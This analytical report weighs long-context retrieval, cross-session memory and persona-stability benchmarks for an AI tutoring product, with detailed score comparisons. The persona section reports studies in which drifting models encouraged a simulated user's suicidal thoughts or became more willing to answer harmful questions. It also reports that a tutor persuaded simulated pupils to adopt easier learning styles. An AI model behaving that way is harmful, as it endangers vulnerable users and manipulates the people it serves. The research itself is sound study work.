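The oldest scores are close to the 12.5% that a model would get by finding all eight passages and picking one at random, while the most recent is nearly perfect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement also reports 100.0% for inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5%.

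Progress between these points was irregular. Anthropic's score rose from 18.5% to 76.0% in five months. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26.3%, the same as its predecessor, although it improved on its predecessor's score at 128,000 tokens, from 77.0% to 84.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than GPT-5.5 in the longest band. OpenAI also reduced its context window from 1 million tokens with GPT-4.1 to 256,000 with GPT-5.2, then restored it to 1 million with GPT-5.4.

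Small differences in the table mean little. *Long Context Benchmarks* lists three eight-needle scores for GPT-5.2 at about 256,000 tokens. OpenAI reported 77.0% for its top length band and 70.0% overall, and Anthropic cited 63.9% from Context Arena, an independent test site. The testers used different reasoning settings and averaging methods. The site Aigazine gives a second figure for Claude Opus 4.6 at 1 million tokens, 78.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 supposedly did better at 1 million tokens (18.5%) than at 256,000 (10.8%), which is hard to explain except by noise or different settings.

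Public leaderboards can be badly out of date. LLM Stats' page for two-needle MRCR at 1 million tokens lists only five models and ranks MiniMax M1 first at 58.6%, although Claude Opus 4.6 scored well above that on the harder eight-needle version.

Models differ too much for any fixed share of the advertised window to describe how much context they can all use. By L80, Scout could use 0.005% of its window and the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro could use 88%. Some guides still offer a fixed share as a rule of thumb. *Long Context Benchmarks* gives 60 to 70% and CodingFleet gives 50 to 65%, although both credit the same analysis, by a site called Awesome Agents.

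### The fall from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 32.2%, down from 76.0% for Opus 4.6. This drop is the strongest evidence in the table against expecting each version to improve on the last. If the tutoring company had deleted its retriever because of the earlier score and then upgraded, it might have needed the retriever back.

Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 itself at the highest reasoning setting, while Opus 4.7's score comes from a comparison that OpenAI published with GPT-5.5. Some of the 44-point fall is probably real, though, because different settings changed GPT-5.2's score by only 13 points. Opus 4.7 also did much worse at shorter lengths, scoring 59.2% between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, compared with 93.0% for Opus 4.6 at 256,000.

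The cause of Opus 4.7's weaker retrieval is much less certain. CodingFleet writes that Anthropic deliberately accepted worse retrieval in exchange for honesty, so that Opus 4.7 declines to answer when information is missing instead of making something up. It attributes this explanation to Anthropic but lists no Anthropic document about Opus 4.7 among its sources. The explanation also fits the test poorly. In MRCR the requested passage is always in the text, so a model that declined only when information was missing would lose no points. Opus 4.7 would have to be declining even when the answer is in the text. For a tutor that needs to draw on a year of lessons, that would still be a retrieval failure.

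The fall is reported but unexplained, so a forecaster should allow some chance that a future version will lose an ability its predecessor had. Such a reversal is unlikely to affect the first question, because one eligible model passing at any time before the deadline is enough. It could still undermine the company's decision to delete its retriever.

### What a near-perfect retrieval score leaves unproved

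On the day of Astra's release, Willison (2026) wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges with long context processing." That claim seems reasonable for finding the right passage among close copies. The tutor's 720,000 tokens of history at session 121 are within the range where Astra scored 96.3%. If the pupil asked for the second explanation of equivalent fractions, Astra could very likely find it without a retriever.

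However, only OpenAI has reported this score, and it is Astra's best at any reasoning setting. The tutor has to begin most replies within five seconds, which may rule out the setting that produced the score. Astra's context window is also too short for the company's first question. It holds 1 million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models.

Accuracy also falls when an answer needs several passages. If Astra found each passage 96.3% of the time and its errors were independent, it would find all three passages for a question about three lessons 89% of the time, and all ten for a question about ten lessons 69% of the time. To reach 95% on three-lesson questions, it would need to find each passage 98.3% of the time, even if it made no mistakes in combining them.

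GraphWalks gives some idea of how well models combine what they find, and scores on it have also risen quickly. GPT-5.5 scored 45.4 on BFS at 1 million tokens, compared with 74.0% on MRCR. Agentpedia, a site that covers AI models, reports from Anthropic's system card that Claude Opus 4.8 reached 68.1 on BFS and Claude Mythos 5 reached 79.4. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the Parents version at the same length, so it has little trouble finding direct links. Most of its BFS errors seem to come from following links over several steps. Its BFS score also falls as the input grows, from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at 1 million. OpenAI's long-context table for Astra has only the two MRCR results, which show near-perfect retrieval, so it doesn't show whether Astra also scores well on GraphWalks.

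Length is not always the main difficulty. On LongBench Pro, a 2026 test of understanding long documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.50 at 8,000 tokens and 71.77 at 256,000. It lost less than three points as the text grew 32 times longer, but it was already missing about a quarter of the marks at 8,000 tokens. The same model scored 16.4% on MRCR at 1 million tokens. A longer effective context would do little to fix errors that already occur in short texts, and a tutor would make them with or without a retriever.

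It is still unclear how much context newer models can use. The News International's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks* reports that both models have a context window of 1 million tokens, the same as the previous versions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* focuses mostly on professional and scientific work. One test it reports, Harvey LAB-AA, requires a model to find the relevant facts across legal documents, apply them to a brief and meet every requirement. GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. This task is closer to tutoring than finding a poem is, but the pass rate also depends on legal reasoning and drafting, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from reading long inputs.

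Claims about long-running work need the same care. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 "stays focused across millions of tokens", which is more than its context window can hold. The model must be working across several windows using notes or summaries, as Astra can in OpenAI's programming tool Codex. This doesn't count as reading a school year as a single input, though it may be just as useful to a customer.

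These scores suggest how much of a gap remains on the company's first question. Suppose a future model had a large enough window, answered the 100 questions about single lessons with Astra's accuracy, and answered the 100 that combine lessons at a rate equal to Mythos 5's BFS score. It would get about 96 of the first group and 79 of the second right. Even with a perfect score on the 100 questions about things that never came up, its total would be about 275, ten short of a pass. The comparison is rough because F1 is not the share of questions answered correctly and lessons are easier to follow than lists of meaningless labels. The score on the last group is even harder to predict because MRCR has no questions about missing passages.

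## Measuring memory that lasts between sessions

Native memory is the ability to keep and use information across sessions without a custom scaffold. It needs its own tests because a model can read a long history well and still carry nothing into the next session. Researchers have published many such tests since 2024, but their scores are hard to compare because "memory" covers at least four abilities.

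The tutoring example shows how recall, replacement, selection and improvement differ. Recall means that the tutor still knows in June that the pupil mixes up numerators and denominators. Replacement means that the tutor plans for May once the exam has moved from June to May. Selection means leaving the pupil's swimming club out of a lesson on fractions, and admitting when the pupil never mentioned something. Improvement means teaching this pupil better in lesson 20 than in lesson 1 by using what worked in the lessons between. A tutor that stored both exam dates and used whichever one a search found first would do well on recall and badly on replacement.

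### What four benchmarks test

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has 500 questions, written by hand, whose answers are hidden in chats between a simulated user and an assistant. The user mentions facts in passing, such as having bought a car while asking for help with insurance. The researchers mix the few relevant sessions with unrelated ones. The standard version has about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens per question. A longer one has 500 sessions and 1.5 million tokens, the same length as in the tutoring company's first question. Some questions concern facts that changed, and 30 concern things the user never said. LongMemEval therefore covers recall, replacement and part of selection, but it doesn't test whether a system gets better at a task.

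LoCoMo is shorter and easier. *Remember Before You're Asked* (2026) counts 10 conversations and 1,986 questions. Published figures for conversation length range from about 9,000 to 26,000 tokens, so any current model can read a whole conversation at once. Many results use only 1,540 of the questions. *MemMachine* (2026) divides these into 841 that need one fact, 282 that combine several, 321 about time and 96 open-ended ones. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) describes the same four groups as the answerable questions, which implies that these results leave out the questions designed to catch systems that invent answers. Wu and colleagues point out that LoCoMo also has no questions about facts that changed.

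BEAM has the longest histories. For *Beyond a Million Tokens*, Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) used language models to generate 100 conversations of 100,000 to 10 million tokens. Each follows one simulated user through a continuous story, so irrelevant parts are harder to set aside than the unrelated chats in LongMemEval. Each conversation has 20 questions, two for each of ten abilities, including keeping track of updated facts, noticing contradictions and declining to answer when the evidence is missing. For most questions, a judging model gives no, half or full credit for each point a good answer must contain.

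*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) introduces MemoryAgentBench, which feeds text to a system piece by piece, much as lessons would arrive. In one part, some numbered facts contradict earlier ones, and the system has to use the later version. In another, it sees labelled examples, such as messages from bank customers sorted into 77 kinds of request, and then has to sort new messages. Learning from these examples is a form of improvement, although a pupil's reactions would not come already labelled.

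| Benchmark | Questions | Tokens of history | Recall | Replacement | Selection | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | 500 | 115,000 or 1.5 million | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| LoCoMo | 1,986, often cut to 1,540 | 9,000 to 26,000 | Yes | No | Only in the full set | No |
| BEAM | 2,000 | 100,000 to 10 million | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| MemoryAgentBench | 2,071 | 103,000 to 1.44 million | Yes | Yes | Little | From labelled examples |

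All the entries for selection are weak because these benchmarks ask direct questions. A system can answer every question about the swimming club correctly and still bring the club up in every lesson. *MemoryArena* (2026) is a better test of improvement because it gives a model linked tasks over several sessions, and the later tasks depend on what the model learned in the earlier ones.

### Full history or a memory system

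If a model does better with the full history than with the parts a memory system selects, the system's main advantage is lower cost. Four papers from 2026 compared the two approaches on LongMemEval, and the memory system scored higher in two of them.

*MemFit* (October 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini answered 64.6% of the questions with the paper's own memory system and 56.8% when it read the full history. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (August 2026) found almost no difference with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 66.6% on the full history and 65.6% with the best memory system. That one-point gap is five of the 500 questions, and the sampling error on each score is about two points. *ZenBrain* (2026) reports 52.2% for the full history and 47.7% for its own memory system.

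*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) tested four models, and all of them scored higher with a mixed retrieval method than with the full history. Mistral scored 19.2% with the full history and 66.4% with only the most recent part of it, while the other three models scored between 7.6% and 16.0% with the recent part. Mistral's 66.4% is very odd because LongMemEval scatters its evidence through the history, so the recent part should lack most of the answers. Something other than memory probably differed in Mistral's run.

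These results fit the idea that memory systems help weaker models most and lose their advantage as models improve. The evidence is thin, because the four papers used different memory systems as well as different models, and three of them tested systems their own researchers built.

Averages also hide differences between abilities. In *ZenBrain*, the full history led by 11.1 points on facts that had changed, while the memory system led by 5.6 points on the user's preferences. Only 30 questions were about preferences, so that second lead amounts to fewer than two questions. On changed facts in BEAM, by contrast, GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.150 out of 1 with the full history at 1 million tokens and 0.342 when it received only the five most relevant exchanges. No model in BEAM's main results scored above 0.053 on noticing contradictions, at any length or with any method.

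BEAM's overall scores also need careful reading. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 0.259 with the full history of 1 million tokens and 0.307 with retrieval, but that entire lead came from questions the model should have declined to answer. Excluding those questions, it scored slightly higher with the full history (0.263) than with retrieval (0.259). Declining is easier when the model is given only five short passages and none is relevant. BEAM's own memory system, LIGHT, which adds running notes and recent turns to retrieval, stayed well ahead even without those questions.

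MemoryAgentBench tests finding information separately from learning from examples. With GPT-4o-mini, simple keyword search scored 60.5 on finding information, compared with 49.2 for the model reading as much history as its window could hold. On learning from examples, keyword search scored 44.5 and the model reading directly scored 48.6. The commercial memory system Mem0 scored only 21.2. Hu and colleagues attribute the weaker learning scores to retrieval supplying only fragments, when learning a pattern requires seeing many examples together. Every system did badly on questions that needed several updated facts at once, with GPT-5-mini scoring highest at 28%.

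Most of these models are small or old. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on finding the right passage among near-copies, so it would probably do far better on recall if given the full history. Its score on replacement is harder to guess, because a model can find both exam dates and still use the earlier one.

Even if the full history gives better answers, a company may prefer a memory system because it is much cheaper. *ZenBrain* used 963 tokens per question, while the full history used about 110 times as many. At $5 per million tokens, each question costs about half a cent with the memory system and 53 cents with the full history.

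### Three routes to native memory

The approach closest to current products is to train models to write better notes for the next session. In one recipe, a model finishes a task and writes notes, and a second copy uses those notes to attempt another task. The trainer rewards good performance on the second task and subtracts a penalty for long notes. This reinforces habits such as deleting an old exam date. The same recipe works for compaction, because a later copy also relies on the summary.

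*Mem-T* (2026) lists several systems that researchers trained to manage memory. MemAgent and Mem1 mainly handle information within a task, while Memory-R1 and Mem-α mainly store facts. *Mem-T* trains on a tenth of LoCoMo, so its LoCoMo score isn't comparable with that of a model that wasn't trained on any of the benchmark. Training changes the weights in all these systems, but the memories they store afterwards are ordinary text.

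A second approach keeps the memory as numbers inside the architecture. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, describes Google's Titans design, which runs a small memory network beside a frozen core model. The memory network predicts incoming information. When the prediction error is large, the information counts as surprising, and the network adjusts its own weights to store it. When the core model later needs the information, it queries the memory network and processes the result with the new text. Unlike the KV cache, which grows with the text, this memory stays the same size.

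Cartridges, another method of this kind, leaves the model unchanged and trains a small KV cache to stand in for a long text. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026), which compares eight ways of updating a model, used caches with 2,048 positions, each trained on 8,192 artificial conversations about the source material.

The third route changes the model's weights while people are using it. In test-time training, the model measures its errors on the incoming text and adjusts some of its weights before it answers. This doesn't necessarily produce lasting memory. The study's version, In-place TTT, resets the adjusted weights between inputs, so a tutor that used it would lose those changes before the next lesson.

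Nested Learning, also from Google, divides the network into parts that change at different speeds, so that fast parts can respond to new information immediately while slow ones protect older knowledge. Sparse memory finetuning gives the network a bank of memory slots and updates only the few slots that the new material uses. An older technique, LoRA, freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. A tutor could in principle have one such set per pupil, which would also keep one pupil's details from reaching another.

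### Catastrophic forgetting

Changing a model's weights to teach it new material can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills. Skills share weights in a neural network, so an update that improves the model's work with fractions can damage its French. The training step measures only the error on the new material, so it doesn't detect this damage.

Researchers try to prevent this by mixing old examples into the new ones, penalising large changes or updating only a few weights. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* that new memories can still overwrite old ones in a separate memory network, even though the core model is frozen and therefore safe.

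*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* measured forgetting on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The researchers trained it on three unrelated subjects in turn (tool use, financial questions and biology), with 500 examples of each, and tested it on all three after each stage. One method, SDFT, trains on the new examples while pulling the model towards the answers it gave before the stage began. Only SDFT finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. GEPA, which rewrites the prompt without changing the weights, raised the financial score by almost 40% and then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage, so instructions in text can overwrite each other too.

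The study's second experiment used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, alongside facts that stayed the same. SDFT's score on unchanged facts initially fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. However, many of the "changes" were only reformatted entries, and the scoring gave no credit for answers that were nearly right. When the researchers removed these faults, the loss disappeared, but SDFT hadn't learned the new facts either. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, reached about 0.22 on changed facts in the last period without harming its recall of the unchanged ones. SDPO, which trains the model on its own better and worse answers, also reached 0.22, and the untrained model scored 0.17.

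So researchers can limit forgetting over a few short rounds of training, at least on a small model. It is harder to get the model to learn a useful amount at the same time. A tutor that updated its weights after every lesson would go through 200 rounds a year, far more than the three in either experiment.

### Can notes do the work of learning?

Some people think that models can learn on the job without changes to their weights. Transformer quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects that scaling current systems will give "something indistinguishable from how humans do it". They argue that a model already learns quickly from what is in its context, so longer windows and better notes can preserve what it learns. Short notes stay in the context, and detailed documents sit in files until the model needs them. More capable models arrive every few months and can read the notes that their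 predecessors left, whereas weights adjusted for one customer would need adjusting again for each new model. People can also read and correct the notes.

Notes suit the tutor well. If the model wrote 300 tokens of notes after each lesson, a full year of notes would take up 60,000 tokens, or 6% of a 1-million-token window.

The opposing view is that some of what people learn at work can't be written down. An experienced teacher may sense from the phrasing of an answer that a pupil is guessing, but be unable to explain how. Dorovatas and colleagues argue that a frozen model can't adapt to fundamental changes in its work, and that relying on ever longer contexts is inefficient and reduces accuracy. They want a model to learn quickly through its context, which can include notes, and to absorb the most general lessons into its weights from time to time.

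A supporter of notes can reply that examples, which a model can keep as text, may still teach a skill nobody can describe. MemoryAgentBench gives this some support. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its weights frozen, averaged 89.4% on sorting messages after seeing labelled examples. But no system scored above 18.3% on recommending films after thousands of turns of conversation about them. That may be partly because the conversations ran to 1.44 million tokens, more than any of the models could hold. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* describes a method between the two positions. It stores past attempts outside the model, retrieves similar ones and uses them to shift the probabilities of the model's next words, without changing its weights.

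*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* mostly favors changing a model's weights, and concludes that prompt-based methods are not enough in most of the situations it tested. Its clearest case is a task with very weak patterns, predicting from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise over the next 30 days. The researchers trained on reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time. Accuracy on later years rose to about 62% with SDFT, while the two methods that carried lessons forward as text did badly. Each year had only 50 test reports, and guessing would get at least 31 of 50 (62%) right about 6% of the time. Near the end of the sequence, there were also hardly any later years left to test.

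In the study's most realistic test, a model carried out linked steps in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and then using it. A written playbook raised Qwen-32B's success rate on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training on a stronger model's successful attempts raised the smaller Qwen-8B's rate from zero to 40.0%. These figures don't show which approach is better, because the models differed and the smaller one learned from the stronger model's attempts instead of its own.

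The study also gives little evidence of how well a leading model could use notes. Writing a good note requires judging what a later copy will need, and an 8-billion-parameter model answering without step-by-step reasoning is probably bad at that. The researchers caution that larger models might behave differently.

The case for storing memory in weights has a similar gap. According to Transformer, the roboticist Chris Paxton called HOPE, which Google built with Nested Learning, "far from use on anything more than toy tasks". HOPE had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said that such models still depend on people to supply neatly packaged training data. An AI tutor would have to decide for itself which parts of a lesson were worth learning.

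On this evidence, notes look sufficient for facts and for rules that people can state. Whether they can carry subtler skills is still open.

### When the learner-profile store can go

The profile store holds information that can be kept well in notes, so the tutoring company doesn't have to wait for models that change their own weights. The pass mark in its second question is 95%, far above the 66.6% that DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored on LongMemEval. The 20 lessons in the company's test are similar in total length to LongMemEval's chat histories, but the tutor's facts may be easier to spot.

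Better retrieval alone might not close that gap. In 2024, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the sessions that contained the answer and had it take notes before answering. It still got 7.6% of the questions wrong. Newer models should make fewer of these mistakes, but a tutor has to find its memories and interpret them correctly.

A pass on the second question wouldn't justify deleting the store on its own. A model could get 15 of the 100 questions about changed facts wrong, answer everything else correctly and still pass. It might then prepare about one in seven pupils for the wrong exam date. The company should set a separate minimum for changed facts, such as 95 out of 100.

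The test also needs to check whether the tutor uses the relevant memories during lessons, when nobody asks about them directly. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces a benchmark, ImprintBench, that includes facts whose relevance is only implied. In the tutor's version, a pupil could ask to start a new topic two weeks before an exam. A tutor whose memory works would suggest revising first. The same lessons should include details that don't matter, like the swimming club, and the markers should count how often the tutor brings them up needlessly.

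To test improvement, the company could have the model teach lesson 20 twice to each of the test's 50 simulated pupils, once with the notes from that pupil's earlier lessons and once with another pupil's notes. The comparison is needed because a good tutor might teach lesson 20 well without help from the notes. Teachers would pick the better lesson in each pair without knowing whose notes the model had used. If the notes made no difference, the teachers would pick the lesson taught with the pupil's own notes for about 25 of the 50 pupils, and the chance of their picking it for 32 or more would be only about 3%.

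Twenty lessons are also only a tenth of the 200 in a school year. Each time the model rewrites its notes, it may drop a detail from September that matters in May. A few pupils should therefore complete all 200 lessons before the company deletes anything.

A model could pass all these tests with a folder of text files. The company should therefore give its main memory question a much higher probability than the twin question, which counts only changed weights and memory states inside the architecture. The twin would resolve YES only if someone turned a method that researchers have tried mostly on small models into a product the company can buy for $2 a lesson.

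## Measuring whether a persona holds

A tutor with perfect notes could still give away every answer, so the company's third question is about persona stability. This is how reliably a model keeps an assigned character, its facts and its rules over a long interaction. Persona drift is a measurable departure from that character as the interaction gets longer.

### What has to hold

The parts of a persona can fail separately. Suppose the tutor's system prompt also gives her a name, Ada, and a single subject, mathematics. The model could get the name right all year while its replies turned curt, or it could stay friendly but give answers before the pupil had tried. The model may also follow a rule until a pupil claims that the teacher has made an exception. Tests therefore have to include pressure, such as the five demands for the answer in each lesson of the third question.

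Providers train their models to behave by default as a helpful, harmless assistant, and a customer's system prompt adds a second character on top. Some drift studies measure only the default character, so their results don't apply directly to Ada.

### Probes, judges and internal activity

One way to measure drift is to question the model at intervals. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." To test a round, they went back to that point in the transcript, replaced the other chatbot's message with a probe question (what do you do in London as a tourist?) and ran a language detector on the answer. The original conversation continued without the probe, so the test couldn't influence later rounds.

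Software can detect French, but it can't easily detect patience, so many researchers use a second model as a judge. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, defined three scores this way. The simplest is

prompt-to-line consistency = lines that fit the persona description / all the character's lines

Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines that contradict no earlier line. For Q&A consistency, a model answers questions about the character based on the conversation so far, and the judge compares its answers with the persona description. If a simulated patient with social anxiety starts looking forward to large parties, the Q&A score falls even if no two lines contradict each other.

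The scores can differ greatly. In open-ended conversation, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.99 on line-to-line consistency but only 0.62 on prompt-to-line consistency, meaning that it rarely contradicted itself but often didn't match the persona in its prompt.

The third kind of measurement uses a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, prompted models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 answers for each. They averaged the activations for each role and for the model's default behaviour. Subtracting the mean of the role averages from the default average gives a direction, the Assistant Axis. Projecting the activations from a new reply onto this axis gives a single number for how close the model is to its default character.

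Projection takes little compute to repeat on every reply, but it requires access to the activations, which API customers don't have. It would also be a poor way to detect the tutor breaking persona. In Llama 3.3 70B, the roles varied mainly along a direction that nearly matches the Assistant Axis, and "tutor" was among the five roles closest to that direction's default end. Ada could therefore start giving away answers with hardly any change in the projection.

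### How assigned characters fade

In Li and colleagues' 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its system prompt less and less over eight rounds and gradually began following the other chatbot's prompt instead. GPT-3.5 also drifted. The researchers suspected attention decay, in which the model gives less weight to the tokens of its system prompt as a conversation grows. In a smaller Llama model, that weight stayed almost level within each reply and dropped between turns. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, this shows only that drift and attention decay occur together. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 are now old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

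In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test on seven newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes each of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of 102 rounds. Half the conversations were interviews about the character's life, and the rest were ordinary requests from real users, such as one for a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each conversation at evenly spaced points and asked the model the same test questions at each one.

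The characters' knowledge, style and consistency all declined as the conversations grew longer, and the decline was steeper with ordinary requests. The models drifted back towards how they behaved with no persona, rather than becoming erratic. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from the default model's had fallen by 41%. One benefit was that the characters, which were at first more willing than the default model to answer harmful questions, became less willing over time.

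Returning to the default is a serious fault in a tutor. Luz de Araujo and colleagues describe a Socratic tutor that starts giving direct explanations. The facts would still be right, but the pupil would lose the practice of working them out. Tutoring also resembles the ordinary requests more than the interviews, so a tutor persona is probably harder to maintain than one in an interview.

There are two reasons to expect Ada to do better than HAL 9000. A patient mathematics teacher is already close to a helpful assistant, so her tone has less room to drift. Her lessons last 40 turns, or 20 rounds, and each one can start with a fresh system prompt. Her rule about answers is the weak point, because it forbids what a helpful assistant would normally do.

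Removing the retriever could make it harder for the model to keep its persona, because at session 121 it would read 720,000 tokens of old lessons on top of its instructions, far more than in any of these experiments. The third question covers this case by including lessons with long histories.

### How the default character drifts

Lu and colleagues tested Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B without a system prompt. Another model played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to their default persona when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. In one case study, Llama eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

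The latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply would fall on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. This suggests that the subject of a conversation matters at least as much as its length, and it fits poorly with the idea that a persona simply wears away over time. A model should stay near its default when a pupil asks practical questions about fractions, but it might drift when the pupil is in tears before an exam. Lu and colleagues note that none of their three models was at the frontier and none used step-by-step reasoning.

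*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models by giving them excerpts from three real Claude Code sessions. The sessions ranged from 3,746 turns to more than 9,600, and only the longest was mainly programming. At chosen points, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the copy a question such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" and discarded the copy. A judge scored each answer from 0 (a firm personal claim) to 3 (the usual assistant manner). The drift gap is the score after meaningless filler of the same length minus the score after the real session.

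On questions about coding, 17 of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.3 points. The gaps ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to 1.00 for Kimi K2.6, though the researchers tested Kimi at only one point in the session. Compaction didn't reliably reset the drift, since the gap grew afterward about as often as it shrank.

These results are weaker evidence about very long conversations than the turn counts suggest. The paper describes the text before each question as about 30,000 characters, or perhaps 7,500 tokens, so the models seem to have read only a small part of each session. Some models also showed a gap as early as the first turn. The models may partly have been imitating the style of the preceding text, and meaningless filler wouldn't encourage that.

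The drift wasn't always harmful. Few customers would mind if a coding assistant preferred Python. But the four Anthropic models also became much worse at obeying an instruction to output only one command, and their answers became at least ten times as long. The real Claude session did help all three models tested when the task was to choose the next step with software tools.

Lu and colleagues found little drift in conversations about code, based on the model's internal activity while it was helping. In *ContextEcho*, Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask the model about itself. A model could stay steady on the task and still answer questions about itself differently, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

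### Does scale help?

An older study, *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, suggests that larger models drift more. Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) tested nine models by having two copies of each discuss 36 personal themes, such as friendship, regret and death. The larger models' answers to personality questionnaires changed more.

That finding comes from models with no assigned persona. The small models' common topics included statements about being a digital system, while the large models talked about their mothers and embarrassing memories. One possible explanation is that larger models were better at improvising a human life and so had more of an identity to change. Choi and colleagues then assigned personas to the models that had drifted most, but this didn't clearly reduce the drift. Both speakers were models, so each could also have contributed to the other's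 drift.

In *Persistent Personas?*, by contrast, larger models lost less fidelity when given assigned characters and a fixed list of user messages. On questions specific to the character, each step up in size reduced the loss by about 18 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 23. Fidelity still fell significantly in the largest models. The analysis had only three size classes, and one contained only Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose size Google hasn't published.

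*ContextEcho* found no simple pattern by provider or by whether a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic's models alone ranged from about zero for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. *Persistent Personas?* is the closest match to the case of a tutor with an assigned character, so scale probably helps there, but none of these studies shows that scale alone would be enough.

### Training can help one character and hurt the other

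Abdulhai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to stay in character, using prompt-to-line consistency as the reward. It played a patient, a student or a conversation partner in dialogues of 10 to 60 turns. Consistency rose by 20.6% for the student, 37.6% for the patient and 58.5% for the conversation partner, and it stayed high in the longer dialogues. A model judge both supplied the reward and scored the result, which could inflate the measured gains, although human raters in a small evaluation also found that the dialogues had improved.

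Ordinary training had caused some of the original problem. Providers reward models for being helpful and cheerful, which can make other characters harder to keep up. A model playing a depressed patient, for example, would often recover after a few turns of sympathy.

Lu and colleagues describe a case where this pull towards the default was useful. They told Qwen 3 32B to play a broker of illegal share tips, and at first it answered unethical requests. After several ordinary questions about how to do research, it had moved back to its default and refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. To keep models near the default, they also tried correcting the activations whenever the projection fell below a set level. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts designed to bring out a harmful persona, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

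Providers have good reasons to want that kind of stability. But if they strengthen the default for safety, Ada may revert to it sooner, because requests like explaining fractions pull a model back to it. None of these studies tested this on a harmless assigned character, so it remains a conjecture. A forecaster shouldn't count a provider's claim of a steadier default as progress on the third question.

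Abdulhai and colleagues' results also affect the company's own tests, which use simulated pupils. Earlier researchers found that a tutor could easily persuade a simulated pupil to adopt a learning style that was easier to teach. If the simulated pupil stops demanding the answer, Ada will pass without facing any pressure. The testers can avoid this by scripting the five demands.

### How far judges agree

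Researchers often report agreement between two judges as kappa, which is 0 when the judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Comparison | What the judges assessed | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and human, Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Whether a reply was a refusal | 98% | 0.96 |
| Model and human, Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Which of two in-character answers was better | 72% | 0.44 |
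| Model and human, Abdulhai and colleagues | Average of all consistency scores | 80% | 0.55 |
| Human and human, Abdulhai and colleagues | Average of all consistency ratings | 73% | 0.30 |
| Model and model, Ding and colleagues | How far an answer kept the assistant manner | not stated | 0.42 |

The averages for Abdulhai and colleagues come from their tables. Their text gives lower averages, including a kappa of only 0.06 between humans, and they don't explain the difference. In both sets, the model judge agreed with people more than people agreed with each other. That doesn't mean the model is a better judge, because when people disagree this much, there may be no settled answer to match. In the first two rows, the only human rater is one of the paper's authors.

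Agreement is highest when the judge has to decide whether something specific happened, such as whether the tutor gave the answer before the pupil tried. Whether the tutor was patient is less specific, so the third question counts insults instead. This makes its result more reliable, but a tutor who sounds bored could still pass.

### What one break in 20,000 turns means

If each of the tutor's turns has the same independent chance p of breaking character, the chance of getting through n turns without a break is

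(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.5%, the chance of surviving 200 turns is 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%. To find the rate that gives a 99% chance, solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.99^(1/200) ≈ 0.00005

That is about one break in 20,000 turns. The tutor takes 20 of the turns in a 40-turn lesson, so 200 tutor turns make up ten lessons, and 4,000 make up a school year.

| Chance of a break per tutor turn | One lesson without a break | Ten lessons | A school year |
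|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 90% | 37% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 99% | 90% | 14% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 82% |

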